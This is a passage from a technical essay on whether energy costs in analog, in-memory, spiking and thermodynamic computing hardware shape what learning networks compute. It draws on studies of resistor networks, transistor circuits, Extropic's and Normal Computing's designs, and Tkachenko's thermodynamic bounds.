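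Power therefore enters the learning rule only as a difference between two states, and the rule doesn't favour low-power solutions. In simulations by Stern and colleagues, training lowered the power of networks that started with high conductances and raised it in those that started near the minimum.

### Scaling the conductances

The two-resistor circuit outputs 0.8 volts whether its conductances are 4 and 1 millisiemens or 0.4 and 0.1 millisiemens, but it dissipates 0.8 milliwatts in the first case and only 0.08 milliwatts in the second. Stern and colleagues point out that, in linear networks generally, multiplying every conductance by the same factor multiplies the power by that factor and leaves the outputs unchanged. Energy and function therefore remain partly separable even where power is part of the learning rule.

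Coupled learning also barely changes the overall scale of the conductances, so their starting values largely determine how much power the solution uses. The sum of each conductance times its rate of change is −(α/η)(P_clamped − P_free). The difference in power is proportional to η², so for very small nudges this sum vanishes and the sum of the squared conductances stays constant. Two resistors that start at 1 millisiemens finish at about 1.37 and 0.34 millisiemens. If they start at 0.1, they finish at about 0.137 and 0.034, with the same output and a tenth of the power.

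Stern and colleagues varied the scale of the starting conductances in simulated networks of 64 nodes, from 10⁻⁴, the lowest value allowed, to 10. Each network had to learn two outputs that were linear functions of two inputs, and they averaged the results over 50 networks and tasks. The error fell by several orders of magnitude at every scale, and lower starting values led to solutions that used less power. But close to the minimum, training took longer, because the learning rule's updates would often have pushed a conductance below the limit. Training therefore used the least energy at a scale somewhat above the minimum.

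Real resistors have a minimum conductance too, and Stern and colleagues add that at low conductances a network becomes very sensitive to small variations in its components. Lower power also doesn't always mean less energy per answer, because the circuit has to charge its capacitance before the voltages settle. Cutting the conductance to a tenth makes settling take about ten times as long, so the energy used while settling stays roughly the same. Low conductances save energy mainly when the circuit stays on after it has settled, or when slower equipment around it determines how long each answer takes.

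### Trading error for power

Stern and colleagues then added power to the quantity that the network minimises:

(1/η) × [P_clamped − P_free + λ P_free].

The number λ sets the weight given to saving power relative to accuracy. Each resistor can still follow the rule using only its own voltages. For small λ, the theory predicts that the power saved grows in proportion to λ while the added error grows with λ², so small power savings reduce accuracy very little. Simulations of 64-node networks with λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻² matched this prediction.

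They also tested the rule on a laboratory circuit, a 4 × 4 grid of transistors acting as adjustable resistors. In each of 150 tasks, they held two nodes at 0 and about 0.45 volts and trained two others to reach 20% and 80% of that range, or 10% and 90%. They tried seven values of λ between 0 and 0.055, and each run lasted 20 seconds. Training reduced both error and power at every value of λ, and runs with larger λ ended with lower power and higher error.

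In the two-resistor circuit, the power term lowers each conductance at a rate proportional to the square of the voltage across it. At an output of 0.8 volts, most of the voltage is across the second resistor, so its conductance falls faster and the output drifts too high. The error term counteracts this drift. If λ is a tenth of η, the two terms balance with the output about 0.04 volts too high, and halving λ halves this offset. A rule that lowered both conductances by the same percentage would save power without adding any error, until one of them reached its minimum. So in an ideal linear circuit, part of the trade-off between power and error comes from the choice of rule.

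A noisy circuit has an error floor, so a small λ can save power without noticeably raising the error above that floor. In simulated networks that classified iris flowers, λ could cut power by about half with little loss of accuracy. Stern and colleagues also tried raising λ whenever the error was below a chosen tolerance and lowering it whenever the error was above. The resulting solutions used less power than those reached by stopping training at the same error, but getting most of this benefit took about five to ten times as much training energy.

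None of this rewards a network for modelling the world. With a very large λ, every conductance falls to its minimum and the task no longer affects the result, just as an empty memory minimises nonpredictive information. The experimenters chose λ, much as a programmer chooses the weight of [an energy penalty on a digital network](), but the circuit measures real voltages across its own resistors instead of calculating an estimate.

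### A nonlinear circuit and its overhead

However large it is, a linear network can't compute XOR. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, describe how the laboratory circuit can. It has 32 pairs of transistors, with one of each pair in a free copy of the network and the other in a clamped copy. The voltage G on a shared capacitor sets the conductance of both:

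k ∝ G − 0.7 − V̄,

where V̄ is the average voltage at the transistor's two ends. Because the conductance depends on V̄, the circuit is nonlinear. It learned XOR in about five seconds, and once trained it settled on each answer within about four microseconds.

Energy and function are harder to separate in this circuit. Lowering G makes a transistor conduct less, but it also increases the relative effect of V̄, which makes the transistor more nonlinear. Lowering every G to save power would therefore change the function. A designer could still separate energy from function by using transistors that carry half as much current under all conditions, which would halve the power without changing any output voltage.

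The trained circuit dissipated 151 microwatts on XOR and an average of 345 microwatts on 29 other tasks. It used 10 to 20 picojoules per transistor for each answer, more than three billion times the Landauer limit. This is a lower bound that excludes the equipment supplying the voltages. Dillavou and colleagues compare it with about 1 picojoule per weight for a commercial AI chip, and project that a miniaturised version of their circuit that settled 100 times faster could use 0.1 to 0.15 picojoules.

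Learning takes far more power than producing answers. The amplifiers and multipliers that apply the rule draw about 100 milliwatts per pair of transistors, at least 10,000 times what one transistor dissipates in use. The power that the rule compares is around 0.01% of what the circuit draws while it learns, so halving it would barely affect the total. Ten seconds of learning takes about 32 joules, enough for roughly 100 billion answers. The capacitors also hold their voltages poorly, so Dillavou and colleagues expect later versions to need digital storage.

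### When the hardware changes the solution

Imperfect components can affect what such a circuit learns, independently of energy. In *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks*, Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025) trained the circuit alternately on two tasks that shared a solution. An ideal network would have stopped changing at that solution. But while the real network trained on one task, its gate voltages drifted along a line of equally good solutions to that task, and its performance on the other task got worse.

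The errors came from a small bias in each learning circuit, and this bias differed from one pair of transistors to the next. In a smaller version with only two adjustable pairs, the researchers measured the biases and used them to predict the errors, with no parameters left to fit. A modified training method called overclamping greatly reduced the problem.

Small physical differences determined which of many equally good solutions the circuit reached. A digital network's result does not depend on physical detail in this way, because digital hardware removes such small differences when it restores each signal to a 0 or 1. But the circuit's drift followed errors in measurement and adjustment, and nothing made it favour solutions that dissipated less energy.

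Larger circuits of this kind exist mainly in simulation. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) reports that they can learn larger tasks and tolerate hardware flaws. In *Unsupervised and probabilistic learning with Contrastive Local Learning Networks*, Guzman, Ciarella and Liu (2025) simulated a network with 500 hidden units and 784 visible units, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit. Its best accuracy on test digits was about 92%, similar to that of the digital algorithm it was modelled on.

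In that design, a comparator at each node turns the voltage into a 0 or 1 by comparing it with a random voltage. The comparators must stay on throughout, but their number grows only with the number of units, while the number of resistors grows with the number of connections. Guzman and colleagues found that the energy per step grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, whereas the energy for the equivalent multiplication on an ordinary processor and GPU approached quadratic growth.

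This is weaker evidence of a saving than it sounds. Each curve shows energy relative to the same machine with one hidden unit, so the comparison doesn't show which machine uses less energy. With a fixed number of inputs, the amount of digital arithmetic also grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units, so the steeper digital curve probably comes from how the computer moves data.

### Weights stored as conductances

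In-memory chips are closer to commercial use. They store a network's weights as the conductances of memory cells arranged in a grid. Each input is a voltage on a row, each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times that voltage, and the currents add up along each column. The grid therefore multiplies and adds without moving the weights. For example, if a column has cells of 2 and 3 microsiemens and the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the current is 0.8 microamps, the result of two multiplications and an addition.

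The grid does not restore these values, so if both conductances drift down by 5%, the result does too. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies the main sources of error as imprecise programming of the cells and noise from the converters. The converters turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents back into digital numbers.

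Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated what these errors do to trained models. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, averaged 74.4% on four sets of multiple-choice questions when it ran digitally. It averaged 27.0%, little better than guessing, on simulated resistive memory with 6-bit output converters, one day after programming.

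They recovered most of the loss without training any weights. Their method subtracts the average input, then mixes the weights and signals so that no single value is much larger than the rest. For example, the mixing can turn four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into four values of size 4, so the converter covers a smaller range and can divide it more finely. Digital steps then undo the mixing, and in exact arithmetic the layer computes the same function as before. On the simulated hardware, Phi-4's score rose to 72.2% with less than 1% more operations.

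The more common remedy is to retrain a model with simulated noise until it tolerates the hardware. Karfakis and Gupta compared their method with published results from such retraining, matching the settings of each earlier study.

| Model and memory type | Unmodified | Retrained with noise | Rewritten without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images), phase-change | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
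| ResNet-50 (images), resistive | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| Phi-3-mini (language) | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Retraining with noise lets the hardware shape the learned function, but it favours functions that still work when the weights contain errors, whether or not they use less energy. The results without retraining show that much of the damage depended on how the function was written onto the grid rather than on the function itself.

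Energy use also depends on how a weight is represented. Many chips store it as the difference between two conductances, because a conductance can't be negative. A weight of 1 could be 3 − 2 or 11 − 10. Both pairs give the same result in principle, but the second dissipates over four times as much power at the same voltage.

The screening-off claim is weaker on such a chip. A power reading could provide information about the output to someone who knows the input and the programmed weights but not how the cells have drifted, because drift changes both the power and the column currents. The reading would add nothing if the person also knew the exact conductances and every converter error, but those details aren't part of a program that anyone could copy to another chip.

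The output converters don't correct errors the way a logic gate does, because a column current can take any value. If it falls on the border between two of a converter's levels, the slightest noise changes the digital result. More levels would reduce the rounding error, but precise converters use a lot of energy and space.

The converters and the remaining digital work also limit the savings. Karfakis and Gupta cite studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100, for models that fit on the chip. If the grids used a hundredth of the energy of digital hardware, but steps that accounted for a tenth of the original energy stayed digital, total energy use would fall by a factor of about nine. Attention stays digital in the designs that Karfakis and Gupta consider, because it multiplies numbers that the model calculates as it runs. Storing weights in a grid would therefore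 not remove the energy needed to read a long context.

### Chips that compute with spikes

A spiking neuron adds up its inputs and sends a spike when the total crosses a threshold. A chip built for such neurons uses roughly a fixed amount of energy plus an amount for each spike delivered, so it uses less when the network is quiet. Stern and colleagues cite proposals for brain-inspired hardware that could use 100 to 100,000 times less power than standard computers. In describing their nonlinear circuit, Dillavou and colleagues call spiking networks powerful for specific tasks, but say that general-purpose designs remain difficult and that the memory needed for learning makes the networks hard to scale up.

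Prediction can directly save energy in spiking hardware, because a neuron tuned to a signal's pattern can encode it in fewer spikes. For the signal that flips one time in ten, a neuron that spikes whenever the signal is 1 fires on half the steps. A neuron that spikes only when the signal changes fires on a tenth of the steps, and a receiver with the starting value can still reconstruct the whole signal. If the signal instead flips nine times in ten, spiking only when it doesn't flip saves just as much.

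This is still energy-cost pressure, since the benefit depends on how much energy the chip uses to deliver a spike. It also has the familiar weakness that a neuron saves the most energy by never firing. Too few spikes can lose information. A receiver that counts up to 15 spikes in a fixed period can distinguish 16 levels, or 4 bits, but with at most 3 spikes it can distinguish only 4 levels, or 2 bits. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated spiking network, the version with an energy term fired less but made more errors.

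Many spiking chips, including Intel's Loihi, are digital. Spikes are part of their logical state, so the number of spikes affects the energy used, but the energy each spike uses does not affect the result. In analog spiking circuits, however, noise in a neuron's voltage can shift or remove a spike and so change the result.

### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up the separation of software from hardware. Kleiner (2024) recounts in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that Hinton described in 2022 how learning could use unknown quirks of a particular device. The learned parameters would then be useful only on that device, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Hinton called this mortal computation. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because the same weights work on any suitable machine.

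In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) show how strongly learned settings can depend on the device. They trained an optical system, which passes shaped laser pulses through a crystal, to recognise spoken vowels. When they trained the settings entirely on a detailed computer model and then transferred them to the real system, accuracy reached at most about 40%. When they ran the real system during training and used the model only to estimate gradients, accuracy reached 93%.

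That experiment concerns fit to a device, not energy. Wright and colleagues expect physical networks to save large amounts of energy, but warn that comparing a device with a digital simulation of it would overstate the savings. A digital computer can usually do the task without simulating the device.

Hinton's definition of mortal computation depends on whether learned parameters work on other hardware, not on how much energy the device uses. A mortal device could waste energy. An in-memory chip might save energy by tolerating noise and still run weights that an operator can load onto another chip, as Karfakis and Gupta assume.

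Kleiner makes the distinction more formal, as part of an argument about consciousness. A processor has an instruction set, which specifies the operations its software can use. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it is built from reference operations of this kind, and mortal otherwise. This definition doesn't involve energy either, so a digital chip that ran at the Landauer limit would still perform immortal computation as long as it carried out the same instructions.

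Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, make much stronger claims about energy. They define a mortal computer by five conditions. It must have a physical boundary and an internal structure that models its surroundings. It must regulate itself to stay in the states it needs to persist. Its inference, learning and changes of structure must all reduce variational free energy, which measures how badly its internal model accounts for what it senses. Its hardware and software must be designed together.

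They argue that such a computer will approach the Landauer limit because it stores and processes information in the same place. In conventional machines, they say, moving data to and from separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. But removing that traffic would not bring a computer close to the limit, because the arithmetic alone still takes about three million times Tkachenko's Landauer benchmark, by Ho and colleagues' estimate. The nonlinear circuit of Dillavou and colleagues has no separate memory to read during use, yet it dissipates billions of times the limit per transistor.

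Ororbia and Friston also hold that optimal inference and thermodynamic efficiency amount to the same thing. They acknowledge that this depends on describing the system's physical dynamics as inference. A low variational free energy means that a model fits well, but it doesn't by itself determine how many joules the hardware dissipates.

Ororbia and Friston's conditions on survival give energy a more plausible role. If a device had to find its own power and avoid overheating or stop working, managing energy would be part of its task. Selection could then favour devices that predicted when power would be available, much as it favours cells that find food. But this pressure would come from the device's whole energy budget, and dependence on particular hardware wouldn't be enough to create it. One of the mortal computers they list is the homeostat, an electromechanical machine that the psychiatrist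 W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. When disturbed, it tried one switch setting after another until its variables returned to their target range, and the power it used didn't affect which setting it kept.

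## Computers that operate near thermal noise

The analog circuits that researchers have built use billions of times the Landauer limit, so saving a few kT would make no difference. Designers of thermodynamic computers aim for energies much closer to kT. A digital chip uses energy to keep the random motion of its electrons from affecting its calculations, while a thermodynamic computer uses that motion as part of the calculation. If the thermodynamic bounds affect what any machine learns, the effect should be strongest in thermodynamic computers.

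### Letting noise do the sampling

A thermodynamic computer consists of noisy components, such as small circuits with fluctuating voltages, whose energy depends on their states. At a fixed temperature the components move randomly between states, and in the long run they visit each state with a probability proportional to e^(−V/kT), where V is the state's energy. A component with two states 1.4 kT apart spends 80% of its time in the lower one. If two components have 2 kT less energy when they agree than when they disagree, they agree 88% of the time. A designer can choose these energies so that the likely states match a useful distribution. Reading the components then gives a random sample from that distribution without anyone having to calculate the probabilities.

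*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built by the company Normal Computing, with eight electrical circuits on a circuit board and switched capacitors connecting every pair. The prototype inverted matrices and drew samples from bell-shaped distributions. Inversion works because the variances and covariances of the fluctuating voltages are the entries of the inverse matrix. For example, if two voltages x and y have an energy of x² + xy + y² in units of kT, each has a variance of 2/3 and their covariance is −1/3. These are the entries of the inverse of the matrix with 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere.

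Another company, Extropic, uses components called p-bits, whose voltage jumps at random between a 0 and a 1. A control voltage sets how much time a p-bit spends in each state. In a network, each p-bit's control voltage depends partly on the states of its neighbours, so the network as a whole samples from a complicated distribution.

### Learning to reverse noise

In *Generative thermodynamic computing*, Whitelam (2025) simulated a thermodynamic computer that produces images. It had 784 display units, one for each pixel, and 512 hidden units. Each unit moved toward lower energy while thermal noise pushed it randomly. Whitelam first imposed a handwritten digit on uncoupled units and let it fade into noise. For each step, the training program calculated how likely a computer with given couplings would be to make the same step in reverse, then adjusted the couplings to make the reverse step more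 likely. After training on three digits, the computer turned noise into digit-like images, some of them unlike anything in the training set. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to reverse noise in a similar way, but with a digital neural network and artificial random numbers.

Whitelam argues that this training also minimises the heat the computer emits as it generates an image. If so, learning the data and saving energy would be the same thing, which is the sort of link the energy argument needs. But the claim seems too strong. For one unit, the loss for a step Δx of the fading is

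(−Δx + μV′Δt)² / (4μkTΔt),

where V′ is the slope of the landscape, Δt is the duration of the step and μ is the mobility, the speed a unit gains per unit of force. When multiplied out, the loss contains two terms that depend on the landscape:

−ΔxV′/2kT + μ(V′)²Δt/4kT.

Summed over the whole path, the Δx term is roughly minus half the energy, in kT, that the unit would release on its way back from noise to digit. By itself, this term favours landscapes that release more heat. The squared term penalises steep slopes and keeps the heat from growing without limit. Whitelam's derivation drops the squared term because it is small in any one step, but it also adds up over a path.

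A computer with no couplings, started in equilibrium, releases no heat on average and generates only noise. In *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing*, Wang and Deng (2026) began training a similar simulated computer with its couplings at zero. The differences they report imply that the trained models released about 1,400 kT per image, so training increased the heat. The loss measures how far generation is from exactly reversing the fading, which is a kind of thermodynamic irreversibility. But the fading starts from the digits, so the data determine what the computer has to reverse.

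The 2025 paper *Thermodynamic Performance Limits for Score-Based Diffusion Models* uses the rates at which entropy changes to derive a limit on how well a diffusion model can fit its data. These rates would be physical quantities on thermodynamic hardware, but on a digital chip they are only numbers in a calculation.

Wang and Deng also found that models with a similar loss can release different amounts of heat. They trained five pairs of models on the same noise. One model in each pair updated its couplings after every step, and the other only at the end of each path. In all five pairs, the model that updated after every step released less heat, by 5.6% on average. The images from these models were also less varied, so the two methods did not learn exactly the same function. Neither method selected for low heat, and the reduction was a side effect of when the updates happened.

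### The same task with different amounts of heat

The heat can vary much more than this without changing what the computer has learned. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (Whitelam, 2026) simulated a computer with 74 units that classified 97.25% of handwritten digits correctly, about as well as a simple neural network. To classify an image, an operator switches on the trained couplings and the image together, lets the units move and reads the outputs at a set time. Switching them on gradually cut total entropy production, a measure of dissipation, more than tenfold and slightly raised accuracy. The computer took longer to answer but returned most of the available energy as work.

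At the most efficient setting, entropy production was at most about 1.6 times the minimum for that running time and change of state. In another test, Whitelam multiplied every energy by a factor λ and added matching noise. The computer ran λ times as fast with the same accuracy and entropy production, but emitted λ times the heat. Even near the physical limit, energy use depended far more on how the computer was operated than on the function it was trained to perform.

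Thermal noise weakens screening off for individual answers. The computer classified about 13% of the test images correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, and it misread one 7 in half of its runs. Someone who knew the whole program and the image could not predict whether the computer would read that 7 correctly in a given run, and measuring the heat from that run might provide some of the missing information. Overall accuracy was still stable, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points.

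In *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission*, Whitelam (2026) selected simulated logic gates for low heat. Each gate had one or two memory units, controlled by ten hidden units. Each memory unit had two energy valleys separated by a barrier of about 12 kT. A genetic algorithm tested 50 gates at a time, kept the best five and made slightly altered copies of them. Some runs selected for accuracy alone. Others minimised either the total heat or the heat from the memory units once a gate was 99.9% accurate.

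| Gate and goal | Error rate | Total heat (kT) | Heat from memory units (kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, accuracy only | none in a million runs | 846 | 157 |
| Erasure, low total heat | 0.17% | 77 | 44 |
| Erasure, low memory heat | 0.09% | 2,387 | −8 |
| XOR, accuracy only | 0.013% | 3,407 | 1,130 |
| XOR, low total heat | 0.14% | 1,270 | 997 |
| XOR, low memory heat | 0.10% | 3,366 | 134 |

The heat of erasure differed by a factor of 31 between gates that did the same job almost equally well. In one version the memory unit absorbed heat because the control units drew energy from it, but the control units dissipated much more themselves. Including heat in the selection goal clearly reduces it. The selection also needed the accuracy threshold, since a gate with no couplings would have emitted no heat and left the bit unchanged. The best erasure gate still used about 110 times the Landauer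 limit.

### Measured and projected energy

Most of the impressive energy figures for thermodynamic computers come from simulations or projections. In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, Whitelam (2025) trained a simulated computer to imitate a neural network that recognises digits. It was 92% accurate, compared with 97.3% for the network. The heat it released varied mainly with the digit shown, and hardly at all between runs on the same digit. Whitelam estimated that a physical version would need about 10⁵ kT per image, including the energy of its inputs and couplings. The neural network needs 26,432 multiply-add operations per image, which take about 5 × 10¹² kT on a digital chip. That is more than ten million times as much, but the estimate for the thermodynamic computer leaves out the energy used by the electronics that would prepare the image and read the answer.

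Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, describe Extropic's design. They built and measured the circuit that produces random bits. It responded to its control voltage as intended, and its output became nearly independent of its earlier value after about 100 nanoseconds. They then modelled a complete cell, including its clock and its communication with neighbours, at about 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per update. A chip would use

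T × K × L² × 2 femtojoules

to generate an image, where T is the number of stages, K the number of updates per cell in each stage and L² the number of cells. With 8 stages, 250 updates and a 70 × 70 grid, this comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Jelinčič and colleagues project that such a chip could match a GPU on small black-and-white pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy. The pictures came from a GPU that simulated the chip. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) likewise attributes the 10,000-fold figure to simulations.

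*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a much larger but digital machine. The machine implements its p-bits in reconfigurable logic chips and searches for low-energy arrangements of a million coupled bits. It reached a target quality with 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU.

| Energy figure | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 to 5.1 times less than a GPU for a million p-bits | Working digital machine | *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* |
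| 2 femtojoules, or 480,000 kT, per cell update | Model based partly on circuit simulations | Jelinčič and colleagues |
| 10,000 times less than a GPU per image | Projection | Jelinčič and colleagues |
| 10⁵ kT per classified digit | Estimate from a simulation | Whitelam |
| 77 kT per erased bit | Simulation | Whitelam |

The second row shows that using thermal noise doesn't by itself bring a machine close to the thermal limit. At 480,000 kT per update, a cell uses about 700,000 times the Landauer limit, so Extropic's projected saving would come from better circuits and shorter wires.

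### When a better model is harder to sample

In Extropic's design, the energy needed to run a model affects what it learns. The chip samples by making small random changes, so it rarely crosses a high barrier between two valleys in the model's energy landscape. Raising a barrier from 5 to 10, in the model's own energy units, makes a crossing about 150 times rarer. Pictures of aeroplanes and dogs form separate clusters with little between them, so a single model that fits both well has a high barrier and needs many more updates per independent sample.

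Jelinčič and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by splitting the job across a chain of simpler models, each of which removes some of the noise. When the trained distribution is still hard to sample, they add a penalty to the loss based on how far the distribution is from one in which every unit is independent. A controller strengthens the penalty when successive samples are too alike and weakens it when they are not.

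This penalty makes a rich model of the data harder to learn, because it discourages correlations, and most of what an image model learns is correlations between pixels. To limit this effect, the programmers make the penalty only as strong as sampling requires. The hardware affects the learned function here through the number of updates a sample takes, which would matter just as much if each update used twice the energy.

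### Slow inference at no cost

A general theory of energy and learned functions has to set aside the details of particular devices. Tkachenko, whose digital benchmark gives the Landauer cost of a token, also worked out what physics requires of an ideal analog network. The theory covers feedforward networks, in which signals pass from one layer to the next, and replaces each connection between layers with a set of springs. If xₙ is the list of values in layer n, the energy is

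H = (κ/2) Σ |xₙ − f(Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ)|²,

where κ is the stiffness of the springs, W and b are the weights and biases, and f is the function each neuron applies. The energy is zero when every neuron has the value the network would calculate. An operator fixes the input, and the neurons settle close to the right answer.

With a single neuron, the energy is a valley centred on the correct value. A new input or weight moves the valley but does not change its shape, so the free energy stays the same. The argument extends to many layers if one describes the network by how far each spring is stretched instead of by the neurons' values. In these coordinates the landscape looks the same for every input and every set of weights. The change of coordinates doesn't stretch or squeeze the space of states, so it doesn't alter the free energy either. The result is

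F = (kT/2) Σ dₙ ln(κ/2πkT),

where dₙ is the number of neurons in layer n. The formula contains no inputs, weights or biases.

If the input changes slowly enough, the network stays in equilibrium and the work equals the change in free energy, which is zero. Unlike a digital memory, Tkachenko's network has a single energy minimum for each input, so it has nothing to erase. The least energy it can use is therefore zero, whether its weights are trained or shuffled.

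This goes further than the argument about digital chips. Slow inference would create no thermodynamic pressure towards one function over another, even in a machine that reached the physical limit, had no digital abstraction and let the input push directly on its parts.

### The price of speed

A real machine has to answer in a finite time, and moving a neuron's value through a noisy medium involves drag. Moving it a distance Δx at constant speed in a time t dissipates Δx²/(μt). For the whole network,

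energy per input ≥ Σ Δx² / (μt),

where the sum covers the movements of all the neurons. Whitelam's efficiency figure for the digit classifier compares the computer with the same kind of limit.

A simple case shows where kT comes in. Thermal noise moves a neuron's value by about √(kT/κ), so a useful signal must move it at least that far. The neuron takes a time of about 1/(μκ) to settle. Putting both into the formula gives

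(kT/κ) / (μ × 1/μκ) = kT.

A deeper network needs signals well above the noise to give reliable answers, but Tkachenko finds that the stronger connections this requires also slow the network down. The two effects roughly cancel. At the fastest useful speed, the network needs about kT for each dimension of its widest layer. The weights don't add to this energy because they determine where the valleys are and stay fixed during inference.

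For a model with 65 billion weights, Tkachenko assumes a width of about a million and calculates roughly 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token, which is at least 100,000 times less than the Landauer benchmark for digital hardware.

Tkachenko tested the theory on a simulated network with 64 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, trained on small images of handwritten digits. When the images changed slowly, the work came within 4% of the drag limit. When they changed much faster than the network could settle, the neurons barely moved, so the work fell again, and accuracy dropped to chance. At finite temperature, accuracy also collapsed once the dissipated work fell below the thermal scale.

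*The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat* (AlMasri, 2026) analyses networks that represent 0 and 1 by hot and cold reservoirs. Each layer has a minimum error rate that no amount of dissipation can reduce, because the temperature of a finite reservoir fluctuates. If that minimum were one in a million and the whole network could be wrong at most once in 10,000 runs, AlMasri's bound would limit it to 100 layers. Well below the maximum depth, the required dissipation grows in proportion to the number of layers. For a given set of reservoirs, the minimum dissipation depends on depth and reliability, so two networks that match in both have the same minimum even if only one of them has learned anything.

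### The price of learning

An operator trains the spring network by fixing both the input and the correct output. If the weights are wrong, the springs stretch, and their energy is the loss. The forces in the springs determine which way each weight should move. Balancing these forces gives the same equations that digital training uses to calculate gradients.

Unlike inference, training requires a minimum amount of energy that slowing down cannot remove. Thermal noise blurs every weight, so the improvement from training must exceed about kT per weight for the network to retain anything. Training needs more energy when examples disagree. If one example pulls a weight with a force of 3 and another with a force of −1, the average force is 1 but the average squared force is 5. The weight then releases five times as much heat as the useful improvement. Tkachenko puts the minimum at a few kT per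 weight for all of training, which is around 10⁻⁸ joules for a model with 671 billion weights.

However, learning only begins at a few kT. In the simulations, the best accuracy was about 91%, and the gap between actual and best accuracy shrank in inverse proportion to the energy used. According to the fitted curve, getting within one percentage point of the best accuracy takes about 56,000 kT per weight, not counting the extra heat from disagreement between examples.

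The formula suggests that learning a pattern shared by many examples would waste less energy than memorising unrelated details, because those examples should pull the weights in similar directions. But this difference in heat does not steer the weights towards general patterns, because they follow the average force however much heat they release.

The theory also has large gaps. It does not cover attention or the normalisation steps between a language model's layers. Because the free energy does not depend on the weights, nothing in the network holds them in place after training. A real device would need some kind of latch, and Tkachenko does not count the energy needed to set and reset it. The energy figures also exclude control circuits, measurement and data conversion, which use most of the energy in real analog machines.

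### Could movement costs select for a function?

Of all these energy requirements, the energy needed for speed depends most directly on what the network computes. It grows with the square of the distance the internal states move between one input and the next, and different functions move them by different amounts. In a network that processes video, a neuron that responds to flickering pixels moves with almost every frame, while one that responds to which object is present moves only when the object changes. At the same speed and signal strength, the second neuron dissipates less energy and also represents something more useful about the world.

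This resembles the 2012 bound on nonpredictive information, which applies more naturally here than to a digital chip because the input does work on the network. But the two quantities differ. Suppose a neuron copies a signal that is 0 or 1 and moves a fixed distance whenever the signal flips.

| How often the signal flips | Nonpredictive information in a perfect copy (bits) | Average movement cost (one flip = 1) |
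|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| One time in ten | 0.469 | 0.1 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.469 | 0.9 |
| Every time | 0 | 1 |

For signals that flip no more than half the time, both energy losses are lower when the signal is steadier. Above that rate they diverge, because a signal that flips every time is perfectly predictable, but a neuron that follows it dissipates the most energy. Reducing the energy lost to movement therefore favours internal states that change slowly, whether or not they predict anything. A feedforward network can't take advantage of the regular flipping, because once it has settled it retains nothing about earlier inputs. As with nonpredictive information, the neuron that loses the least energy is one that ignores its input.

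The energy needed to change the internal states also depends on the order of the inputs. Showing all the 3s and then all the 8s would probably reduce it without changing the network. If the inputs were unrelated requests from different users, there would be no slow changes to follow, and saving energy would mostly mean making the internal states more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

Differences in how much energy networks dissipate when they move would lead to selection only if something kept the networks that dissipate less. A designer could add the measured heat to the loss, as some experimenters have done with resistor networks, or use a genetic algorithm like the one that evolved Whitelam's gates. Selection might also occur without anyone measuring heat in a device with a fixed power supply, if networks that moved less could process more examples and so learn more. A device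 that had to gather its own energy to keep running would be under similar pressure. In each case, the network would also have to perform a task well enough that it could not ignore its input.

The saving would also have to be large enough to notice. A network with a million moving coordinates dissipates about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per input at Tkachenko's limit. Halving that would save 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which is the modelled energy of a single cell update in Extropic's design, and generating one image would take about ten million updates. The equivalent loss is much larger in ordinary analog circuits, where it comes from charging the wires. Selection could act on differences in that loss sooner, but the pressure to save energy would then depend on the capacitance of the wires, not on kT.
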